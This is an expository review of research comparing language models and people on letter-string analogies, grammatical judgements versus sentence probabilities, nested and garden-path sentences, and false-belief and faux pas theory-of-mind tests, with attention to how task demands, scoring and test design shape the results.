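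Another result from Webb and his colleagues makes the dispute harder to settle. They asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, using distances from two back to two forward, and it was right only 10.8% of the time. Guessing within that range would have scored at least 20%. GPT-4 could therefore find a letter's neighbour but could not reliably say how two given letters were related. An analogy requires both, because the solver has to recognise the relation in the example before applying it to the new string. Recognising relations is close to what most people mean by reasoning by analogy, so if GPT-4 could not do this alone, the code did more than keep track of letter positions. However, giving a distance as a number is harder than saying whether one letter follows another, so the 10.8% may understate what GPT-4 could recognise.

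Webb and his colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did this without being told to. Psychologists call this re-representation. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) lists it among the parts of analogical reasoning that the GPT models seemed to have difficulty with when given new alphabets. If re-representation is part of analogical reasoning, GPT-4's choice of a good one is evidence of that ability. But its success is little evidence of whether it can reason about an unfamiliar order directly, which is what Lewis and Mitchell wanted to know.

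Needing code does not by itself show that an ability is narrow, because people need support too. Few people could solve the harder puzzle after hearing the alphabet read aloud once, but that would not show that they cannot reason by analogy. A better test of generality is how many different problems the system can solve with support. GPT-4 with code did equally well with two shuffled alphabets, so its method did not depend on one particular order. But it did much worse on some types of problem than others, and it never corrected a sequence in the intended way.

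Some of those wrong answers are defensible. In one sorting problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to do the same to h r q a j. Sorting by the new alphabet gives j r q a h. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 20 wrong answers on fixing sequences, 16 followed a valid alternative rule. Lewis and Mitchell classified 39% of the human errors they examined as following alternative rules, compared with 22% for GPT-4 without code and 6% for GPT-3.

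As with o3 and Python on the grid puzzles, this result is for GPT-4 and its code tool combined. The combined system solved new puzzles and could usually explain the rule, which refutes the claim that GPT-4's analogies only reproduced puzzles from its training data. The result does not show that GPT-4 alone had a human-like ability and failed only because it counted poorly.

### Failures that counting does not explain

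GPT-4 also does worse on altered items that need no counting, so counting is not the whole problem. In their longer study, Lewis and Mitchell tested it on digit matrices, which work like Raven's matrices but with digits in place of drawn patterns. The blank to be filled is normally in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could tell where the blank was, since it named the right position in all nine of the checks they ran.

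Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected GPT-4, which still scored 79%. This is evidence against the idea that it had merely memorised patterns of digits. GPT-4 seems to have learned something about the patterns that applies to new symbols but depends on the usual layout, so neither "it can reason by analogy" nor "it only recites" describes its performance very well.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, tested the counting explanation more directly. They gave simple letter-string puzzles to adults, to children aged seven to nine and to four language models, first in the usual alphabet, then in the Greek one and finally in a list of symbols. The models received the Greek letters by name, as "alpha", "beta" and so on. The percentages of correct answers were:

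| | Usual alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o easily beat the children with the usual alphabet but did worse than they did with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama was poor at this with symbols, so trouble finding positions in the list may explain much of its decline on the analogies. Claude 3.5 did similarly well in all three alphabets, but its analogy score fell by 22 points, so finding positions cannot have been its only problem.

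Unlike the children, the models were limited to ten tokens per answer, which left almost no room to work through a puzzle in writing. Naming one symbol takes a single lookup, but an analogy takes several. Claude may have been able to do each lookup but not all of them at once. If so, it failed because its computation at test time was limited, not because it counts poorly or can't see analogies.

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, also did worse the further the alphabet departed from the usual order. This decline does not help to choose between the explanations, because it would appear both in a model relying on memorised sequences and in one that counts badly. Each letter that moves leaves a model that counts badly with fewer places where it can rely on the order it already knows.

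### Reasoning models in 2026

Long and colleagues gave the shuffled-alphabet problems to five newer models in 2026, using 600 problems for each size of step:

| Model | Correct with a step of one (%) | Correct with a step of two (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

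The gap has closed for GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model. All of the five models except GLM-5.3 also beat the 51.5% that Webb's participants scored with steps of two. The comparison with people is loose because Long and colleagues did not test any people themselves.

Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet, and the benchmark has been public for years, so some models may have seen its problems in training. Altered items can reveal memorised answers only while the items are new. Testing the models on a freshly shuffled alphabet, like the second one Webb and his colleagues tried, would be an easy way to check. Long and colleagues also do not say whether the models could run code, so their results cannot show that GPT-5.4 managed without it.

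Counting has become much less of an obstacle. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting task on which six models averaged 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. Two Claude models were right every time in both settings. The task had only five items and did not involve finding places in an unfamiliar alphabet, but the improvement suggests that models can now use written reasoning for much of what GPT-4 needed code to do. GPT-5.4 also improved on the step-of-one analogies, from 89.3% at low reasoning effort to 99.2% at high effort. More reasoning could have improved its counting, its search for the rule, or both.

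Printing a number beside each letter of the new alphabet would help separate these possibilities. A model with code and reasoning switched off would no longer have to count but would still have to find the rule. If its score rose to the level it reaches with the usual alphabet, difficulty with counting would convincingly explain the gap.

The weaker models' remaining errors also vary by problem type. With steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B fixed only 3% of the faulty sequences and GLM-5.3 only 7%, although Qwen solved 63% of the problems overall. A general weakness at counting would not obviously explain such a low score on one type. GPT-4 with code scored zero on this type, mostly because it followed other valid rules, and the newer models may be doing the same. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer, so their scores don't show whether a model found a different rule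 or none at all.

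## Grammar tests: asking for a judgement or measuring probabilities

The question itself can hurt a language model's performance on a grammar test, much as the need to count may have hurt performance on the letter-string analogies. Asking a model whether "every child have studied" is correct English is meant to test whether it has learned to match verbs to their subjects. But to answer, the model also has to understand a question about grammar and reply in the right form.

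Researchers can also test a model's knowledge of grammar without asking it for a judgement. A language model assigns probabilities to words, so they can compare the probabilities it gives "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The two methods often lead to different conclusions, and researchers have argued about which to trust.

### One pair of sentences, two tests

The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on to the end. The result is tiny, so researchers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying:

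log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 given word 1) + log P(word 3 given words 1 and 2) + …

Here is the sum for both sentences, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Word | Probability with "has" | Log | Probability with "have" | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| child | 0.02 | −3.9 | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| has / have | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.0005 | −7.6 |
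| studied | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.002 | −6.2 |
| Whole sentence | 0.000000001 | −20.7 | 0.00000000002 | −24.6 |

The correct sentence's total is 3.9 higher, which makes it about 50 times as probable, so the model passes. Linguists call two sentences like these a *minimal pair* because they differ only in the feature under test. The shared words affect both totals, so a rare word or a long sentence does not favour either sentence.

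To get a judgement instead, the researcher puts both sentences in a prompt, asks which is more grammatically correct, and tells the model to answer 1 or 2. Suppose the correct sentence comes first and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.3. With the order reversed, it gives "1" a probability of 0.5 and "2" a probability of 0.4. It has chosen "1" both times and scores 50%, the same as guessing. Yet each answer was more probable when it meant the correct sentence, so the model did respond to the grammar, but less strongly than it favoured answering "1".

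### A larger gap in weaker models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared the two methods in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most of their sentences came from 650 minimal pairs in BLiMP, a large collection of such pairs. Comparing probabilities generally gave higher scores than asking for a judgement. The Pythia and OLMo models did little better than chance when asked.

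Their main interest was whether the gap between the methods depended on the size of the model. They measured it in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. If a small model scored 80% by probability and 55% when asked, the gap would be 1.2. For a large model with 90% and 85%, it would be 0.5. They ran similar comparisons for three other abilities, each with a more and a less demanding test:

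| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Smaller gap in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Say which sentence is more correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |
| Predicting a word | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Analogies between rows of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
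| Trick questions | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with the tempting one | Not reliably |

In one of the trick questions, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting answer. Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers, so greater size did not simply mean greater capability on these questions.

Word prediction gives the clearest evidence that asking a model a question can hide an ability it has. The probability a model assigns to the next word is its prediction, so if it does worse when asked what comes next, the question must be the cause. In grammar tests, it is debatable whether the probabilities measure knowledge of grammar.

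Hu and Frank took the idea from research on children. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, long before they can say the word, and extra demands generally hurt younger children's performance more than older children's. The researchers also tested OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model on word prediction and analogies at ten points during its training, and the less demanding tests revealed each ability earlier. Hu and Frank claim only that small models and young children both have less capacity for handling a test's extra demands, not that a small model resembles a young child.

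The result for grammar is only just statistically significant, and Hu and Frank used only one wording of the question. Also, none of the models had received the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Models without that training have had little practice at answering questions, so the gap may be much smaller in the models most people use.

### Nested sentences and unequal preparation

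A test that measures probabilities can still be unfair, as a dispute about nested sentences shows. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the subject "man" and its verb "holds" both sit between the subject "keys" and its verb "are". Many linguists consider recursion, the ability to put one structure inside another of the same kind, central to human language.

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on such sentences. The researchers stopped each sentence before each verb and compared the probabilities of the verb's singular and plural forms. Without a phrase like "near the cabinet", the models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb. Adding the phrase brought the accuracy of all four below chance when the inner subject was singular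 and the other two nouns were plural. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they usually gave "hold" a higher probability than the correct "holds".

The comparison with people came from an earlier experiment on 61 Italian-speaking students, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). The students read sentences one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. They had 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and after every sentence they were shown whether they had been right. Even so, they did only slightly better than chance on the inner verb of the hardest sentences (p = 0.028). GPT-2 was tested on English sentences, without the practice or feedback.

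Andrew Lampinen made the comparison fairer by putting examples in the prompt, using two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) summarises the results. With two examples, the version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The version with 70 billion did better than people on almost every type of sentence. Eight examples improved both versions significantly. Millière reports that Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that the students seemed to be near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after the practice sentences.

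The examples probably showed Chinchilla what kind of text to expect rather than teaching it the grammar, since two sentences are very little to learn English agreement from. The students had far more help. Chinchilla's larger size probably does not fully explain its success, because GPT-3, which is also much larger than GPT-2, did no better than chance on the difficult sentences without examples. Lampinen's results refute the general claim that Transformers cannot handle these sentences, but they leave open whether the smaller models, such as GPT-2, could.

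Newer models do far better than people on even harder sentences. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested both on sentences with two levels of nesting, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", and asked whom the student liked. People were right 32% of the time, GPT-4.1 90%, and o3 and GPT-5 98%. Both people and models first saw practice items without the difficult structures.

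This time the conditions favoured the models. People saw each word for less than half a second, could not go back, and had five seconds to answer before the researchers marked them wrong. The models had access to the whole sentence. The 66-point gap between people and GPT-5 therefore reflects human memory under time pressure more than a difference in knowledge of grammar.

GPT-5 did much worse, at 47%, on garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader into a wrong interpretation. For example, "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" does not say that the man hunted the deer. That score came from a low reasoning setting. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5's accuracy on sentences of this type rose from 32% to 87%, so even this weakness came mostly from too little computation.

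### Eighty sentences and a habit of saying yes

The best-known claim that language models fail at grammar comes from a test that used direct questions. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. The sentences, half of which were correct, covered eight features of English, including nested clauses and the order of adverbs. The researchers asked about each sentence ten times.

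The models were two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and the ChatGPT of February 2023. All three scored below 60% and often changed their answers when asked again. The researchers also tested 80 English speakers. People and models did not differ reliably on the correct sentences, but people were much better at rejecting the incorrect ones. People's answers also became more accurate and more consistent as the questions were repeated.

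The models tended to say yes whatever the sentence. Because half of the sentences were correct, one can work out from each model's accuracy and its share of yes answers how often it accepted each kind. The last column gives d′, the measure from the n-back studies that separates sensitivity from a general preference for one answer:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Yes answers (%) | Correct sentences accepted (%) | Incorrect sentences accepted (%) | d′ |
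|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 69 | 51 | 0.5 |
| davinci3 | 55.6 | 89.1 | 95 | 84 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0 | 75.0 | 82 | 68 | 0.4 |

All three models accepted correct sentences more often than incorrect ones, so their answers were not random. But their bias towards answering "yes" does not explain the whole failure, because a d′ of about 0.5 is poor even after allowing for that bias.

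Dentella and her colleagues thought it unlikely that the models had misunderstood the question, partly because chatbots usually warn the user when they cannot carry out a request, and no such warnings appeared. This argument is weak because in the n-back studies, Qwen 14B did the wrong task throughout without any sign that it had misunderstood.

They have a better argument about the burden of proof. If defenders can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for machines, nothing could count against the claim that models have human-like language. Defenders therefore need a test that models can fail. Minimal pairs are such a test, since GPT-2 failed on nested sentences when researchers compared probabilities. According to Millière, it also performed at chance on some sentences where a word like "himself" had to match a distant subject.

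### The same sentences as pairs

*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) paired each of the 80 sentences with a new sentence that differed only in the feature under test, and compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 gave to the two. Both models gave the correct sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs, except those with nested clauses. People had also done badly on the nested sentences, getting 47% correct. The higher a sentence's probability relative to its partner's, the more often people had accepted it in the original study (the correlations were about 0.7).

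They also questioned some of the answers that Dentella and her colleagues counted as correct. The original study marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of people accepted it. It also marked sentences as ungrammatical for using "themselves" to refer to one person, which many English speakers do. A model could lose points on such items for giving the same answer as many people.

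Finally, they gave the models the same instructions as people. People in the original study had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could answer in any form. The preference for yes then disappeared in every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were not in the original study, now scored higher than people, but davinci2 and davinci3 still performed near chance.

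The two original models still judged sentences badly when given the same instructions as people, so unequal instructions do not explain their poor judgements. The evidence that they learned the grammar comes almost entirely from the probabilities.

### Whether probability can stand in for a judgement

The original researchers replied that this comparison applies a double standard. In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) and at greater length in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024), they object that people judged single sentences, while Hu and her colleagues compared the models' probabilities for pairs of sentences. Nobody can read sentence probabilities from a person's brain. Fewer than half of the sentences in the reanalysis came from the original study, and Hu and her colleagues did not test people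 on the new ones.

They also argue that a sentence either breaks a rule or does not, and that people can tell without seeing a better version beside it. If probability reflected grammar, some level of probability should separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. They looked for the best threshold using *surprisal*, the log probability with its sign reversed. The best threshold classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as when the models answered questions. For Hu and Frank's 13 models, the figures ranged from 55% to 61%.

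But a threshold is a poor test of grammatical knowledge, because surprisal also depends on the length of the sentence and how common its words are. In the worked example, the correct sentence has a surprisal of 20.7 and the incorrect one 24.6. A longer correct sentence, "every child in the village has studied", might have a surprisal of 28. A threshold high enough to accept it would also accept "every child have studied". This would happen even with a model that had learned English agreement perfectly. Leivada and colleagues tried dividing surprisal by the number of words, which made the results slightly worse and does not correct for rare words.

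Linguists have scores that correct for both. One of them, called SLOR, is:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P(words alone)) / number of words

Here P(words alone) is the probability of the words based on their frequency, ignoring their order. Lappin describes experiments in which he and colleagues compared such scores with people's ratings of single sentences. Scores from an older kind of network correlated at 0.53 with the ratings. Scores from early Transformers, corrected for length alone instead, correlated at 0.70 to 0.74. Single-sentence probabilities therefore contain a good deal of information about what people find acceptable, but not enough to replace a judgement.

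The deeper objection is that a sentence can be correct but improbable, or incorrect but common. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) illustrates this with the correct sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" and the incorrect sentence "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Grammaticality therefore can't be defined as probability. The objection matters less for minimal pairs, which only test whether the mistake lowers the probability of an otherwise identical sentence.

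Leivada and colleagues suggest that even when a model compares two sentences, it may favour the correct one merely because similar wording is more common in its training text. Researchers have tested this by replacing the content words with random ones, which produces nonsense like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Nobody is likely to have written the resulting sentences before. Millière reports that older networks matched verbs to distant subjects almost as accurately in this nonsense as in ordinary sentences, and that a Transformer did even better. At least for subject-verb agreement, the models had learned something more general than which words occur together.

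Both sides are partly right because they are asking different questions. Comparing probabilities can show whether a model has learned a pattern of grammar, even though there is no equivalent measure for people. Showing that a model judges sentences as people do requires judgements from both, and davinci2 and davinci3 did fail that test. Someone choosing a model to correct essays should also ask it for judgements, since a preference that appears only in its probabilities will not help a student.

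Researchers can also make the comparison fairer by asking people to choose between two sentences instead of judging one. On BLiMP, people picked the correct sentence about 89% of the time, while GPT-2's probabilities favored it 82% of the time. Running the same test with the pairs that Hu and her colleagues wrote would answer much of the complaint about double standards.

Leivada and colleagues also found a weakness in how the reanalysis scored direct answers. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and her colleagues counted the final C as a correct judgement. A person would probably not have received the point for this reply. Such replies do not explain the high scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but those models may have seen the test sentences in training, because the original researchers had already put them online.

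### How good the human scores are

*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) also reanalysed earlier work, a 2024 comprehension study by Dentella and others, to see whether people had been given too much help. The items were short puzzles about who did what to whom. One says that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, then asks whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no, although somebody who kisses two people may well be kissed back.

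People had scored about 90% in the original study. Goldberg and her colleagues gave the puzzles to 120 people. The half who could look back at the statements while answering scored 85%, and the other half scored 73%. GPT-4 had scored 81% and the open model Falcon 76%, both higher than the people who could not look back. A newer OpenAI model, o1, got everything right. The researchers conclude that the original study overestimated people.

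That conclusion is doubtful, because a language model can always look back at the statement, as it can at the letters in an n-back test. GPT-4 did slightly worse than people who could reread, which is the fairer comparison. Testing people from memory is reasonable for studying how they normally understand speech, but it gives the models an advantage.

The evidence that the original study underestimated models is stronger. Goldberg and her colleagues rescored the models' longer answers and judged that a quarter of the original marks were too harsh or wrong. They also measured the probabilities that Llama 2 70B gave to the expected and unexpected answers, and the expected answer was more probable on every item. People and the weaker models did worse on puzzles about kissing, hugging and greeting, which suggests that some of their mistakes were sensible inferences about what usually happens.

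The 120 people also rated seven sentences that the 2024 study had used to illustrate GPT-3's failures at grammar. They disagreed with the official answers on most of them, and the study had marked GPT-3 wrong for several judgements that ordinary speakers share. On average, they rated "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which linguists consider grammatical, 2.1 out of 7, and "More people have been to Russia than I have", which is officially ungrammatical, 4.9.

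GPT-4o rated seven new sentences of the same kinds, and its ratings matched the official answers on two. When the researchers asked for the ratings that professional linguists would give, its ratings matched on five. Seven sentences are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that "is this grammatical?" can mean "would linguists accept this?" or "would most people accept this?" A model may know both answers and have to guess which one the tester wants.

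### When asking works better

The advantage of probabilities that Hu and Frank found depends on the model. Lappin describes a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues, who asked several vision-language models to rate sentences and compared the ratings with people's. For the open models, they also compared people's ratings with the sentences' probabilities, corrected for factors like length. LLaVA 1.5 had little training in following instructions, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.39 with people's, while its probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.72.

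Models that were better at following instructions showed the reverse. For InternVL3, the correlation was 0.88 when the researchers asked for a judgement and 0.72 when they used probabilities. For Qwen2.5, it was 0.84 and 0.79. Once a model can follow the instructions, its judgement can exclude influences on probability that are unrelated to grammar, such as an unusual topic.

This is convenient because outside researchers can often only ask for judgements. Leivada and colleagues point out that by 2024 OpenAI had stopped giving users word probabilities for most of its models. Hu and her colleagues therefore could only ask GPT-4 for judgements. With small open models, a tester can use both methods and treat a large gap between the results as a sign that the question is interfering with the test.

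## False-belief and faux pas tests: misleading failures and misleading passes

The wording of a question can hide what a model has learned about grammar, and also what it has worked out about people. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel *theory of mind*. They often test it with short stories followed by a question, which are easy to give to a language model. Some models have failed these tests even though they could draw the right conclusion, while others have passed because they favoured an answer that happened to be correct.

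In one false-belief story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves. The reader has to predict where John will look for the cat when he comes home. The answer is the basket, because John did not see Mark move the cat. The reader knows that the cat is in the box and has to keep John's belief separate from the facts. In another version, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the reader has to say what she believes is in it.

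The faux pas test is about remarks that hurt somebody by accident. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The reader has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but this isn't stated in the story, so the reader has to infer it from how friends normally behave.

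### Early passes and small alterations

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski gave false-belief stories to several language models. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability that John would look in the basket and a 99% probability that Sam believed the bag held chocolate. Kosinski concluded that the best models performed about as well as nine-year-old children, and that either the models had a theory of mind or the tests did not measure one. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for the final version of the study. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compares to the performance of six-year-olds.

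Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed Kosinski's stories so that the usual answer was no longer right. The altered alphabets in the letter-string puzzles served the same purpose. GPT-3.5 kept giving the usual answer:

| Change to the story | Usual answer, now wrong | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it (%) | What the change adds |
|---|---|---|---|
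| Sam's bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95 | Inferring that Sam sees the popcorn |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98 | Inferring that the label tells her nothing |
| A friend has told Sam that it is popcorn, and she believes him | Chocolate | 97 | Choosing between two sources of information |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87 | Very little |
| John's containers are transparent | The first container | 94 | Inferring that John sees the cat |
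| The cat is *on* the containers, not in them | Basket | 97 | Inferring that the cat is in plain view |
| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | Basket | 97 | Using a message as well as what John saw |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99 | Very little |

The failure on the question about Mark is the hardest to excuse. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so answering correctly requires no knowledge of transparency or trust. GPT-3.5 seems to have picked up a pattern in which people in such stories look in the wrong place. Even here the wording mattered, since the probability of "basket" fell to 54% when the sentence to complete was about where Mark would look instead of where he thought the cat was.

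The story in which Sam cannot read is a weaker test. She cannot see into the bag either, so she has no reason to believe that it contains chocolate or popcorn. Neither food is therefore a correct way to complete the sentence GPT-3.5 was given, "She believes that the bag is full of".

Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine can multiply 5 by 5 and 3 by 7 but not 213 by 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. But many people who know how to multiply would get 213 times 261 wrong without pencil and paper. Failing a harder item therefore shows that the method is missing only if someone who has the method could pass it.

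A later study by Strachan and colleagues gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed that people would hardly ever fail. The GPT models still did worse than people.

### Taking the transparent container apart

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which models went wrong. In one of their 14 stories, a transparent container of ice cream has a label that reads "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model then has to say which of the two foods she loves eating, which depends on what she thinks she has found. The researchers added or changed a few words at a time and collected 20 answers to each version of each story:

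| Version of the story | GPT-4 correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 20 |
| The container is "see-through" | 20 |
| Anna also looks at the container | 40 |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27 |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56 |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 20% means GPT-4 usually followed the label. Explaining transparency in plainer words made no difference, so the word itself was probably not the obstacle. The last sentence in the table helped most, and it differs by only a few words from the one about recognising the label. Its benefit therefore did not come just from lengthening the story or mentioning something Anna recognised.

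Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did not infer that someone looking at a transparent container will recognise its contents. Whether this excuses GPT-4's failure on the test depends on what the test is meant to measure. As Pi and colleagues point out, understanding that people learn things by seeing them is arguably part of theory of mind, and Ullman notes that young children understand this. But a model can miss this inference and still be able to reason about a false belief once it knows what the character has seen. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% even with the most helpful sentence, so it must have had other problems.

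### Why GPT-4 would not commit itself

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's open model Llama 2 70B a set of five tests. Besides false belief and faux pas, these covered irony, hints, and "strange stories", in which the reader explains why a character says or does something that isn't literally true. Each model took every test in 15 separate chats. Altogether 1,907 people took part, 250 of them in these five tests and the rest in follow-up experiments. The table compares the models' scores with people's:

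| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | No reliable difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | No reliable difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

The researchers wrote new stories for every test except irony, whose items were not publicly available. GPT-4 did about as well on the new stories as on the published ones, so its success did not depend on having memorised particular stories. However, new false-belief stories follow such a regular pattern that a model might still pass by using a shortcut.

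In the faux pas test, GPT-4 recognised that Lisa's remark would hurt Jill, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually replied that the story did not make this clear. The GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses. "Unclear" is strictly true, but the test counts it as a failure.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have been unable to infer anything about what Lisa knew. It might have identified both possibilities but been unable to tell which was more likely. Or it might have inferred that Lisa probably did not know, but been too cautious to say so without proof.

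To find out, they asked the models whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know. If GPT-4 could not make the inference, the new wording should not have helped. If it could not rank the possibilities, it should have called them equally likely. If it was merely cautious, it should have answered correctly, because it no longer had to treat a likely explanation as certain. GPT-4 got every story right. GPT-3.5 also improved a great deal but still missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

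The researchers suggest that the caution came from training meant to stop the models from making things up. This is plausible, but they could not compare GPT-4 with a version without this training. The scoring method also lowered GPT-4's result. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 detected 92% of faux pas, close to the 95% for adults without autism. Each story in that study was worth several points, whereas Strachan and colleagues counted only the question about what the speaker knew, which was where GPT-4 hedged.

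### How Llama 2 got a perfect score

Llama 2 was the weakest of the three models on most of the tests, yet it scored 100% on the faux pas test in 14 of its 15 chats. In every faux pas story, the speaker did not know the fact that made the remark offensive. A model that always answered that the speaker didn't know would therefore get full marks without using the story, both on the original question and on the reworded one that GPT-4 had answered so well.

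Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, who was awkward at school and spent his time writing poetry, meets his old classmate Amanda at a reunion years later. In the faux pas ending, she tells him she hopes that an awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't there. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks, "Do you still write poetry?", which implies that she knows who he is. Each of 900 people answered a question about one ending of one story, and each model gave 270 answers.

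People and GPT-4 usually adjusted their answers to the ending. Both answered that Amanda did not know more often when the story ended with the faux pas than when it ended neutrally, and that she did know more often when it ended with the question about poetry. GPT-4 therefore did not succeed on the reworded question just by tending to say that characters don't know things. It was still more cautious than people, answering that it could not tell in 42 of 90 cases with a neutral ending, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

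Llama 2 showed no reliable difference between the neutral ending and the one that implied knowledge. This result alone is inconclusive, because the statistical evidence for "no difference" was weak and Llama 2 did respond to the faux pas ending. But the bias was obvious when the models were asked whether anyone in the story had said something they should not have. Llama 2 answered yes every time, even when Amanda had only asked where the bar was. People answered yes to 19% of the neutral stories and GPT-4 to 15%.

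On the original test, the model that could draw the right conclusion scored below people, while the model whose answers depended less on the story scored above them. More stories of the same kind would not have corrected this, because the right answer to each would still have been no.

### Matching answers or matching the computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman think researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models partly because some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people about what somebody believes, while others ask whether it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. Both sides could be right, since studies that credit models with a theory of mind mostly rely on matching answers, and studies that deny it mostly use altered stories to argue that the computation is different.

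They prefer to test how a model computes its answers, and compare the problem to multiplication. A model that looks up answers in a table will get every stored problem right, and if its developers add each problem it fails, its score will keep rising without the model learning to multiply. The same could happen if a company trained its model on published altered stories. In Ullman's view, this distinction also resolves Kosinski's dilemma, because we can accept a test as valid for children and still doubt a machine that passes it if we have other reasons to think that children and machines produce their answers differently.

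Psychologists disagree about how people work out what others believe. People may apply something like a theory of how beliefs cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go directly from visible cues to a judgement. A researcher has to decide which method people use before checking whether a model uses it too. A model could also have the same capability but use a different method. Studying the model's method is still useful because it helps to predict which new stories the model will get wrong.

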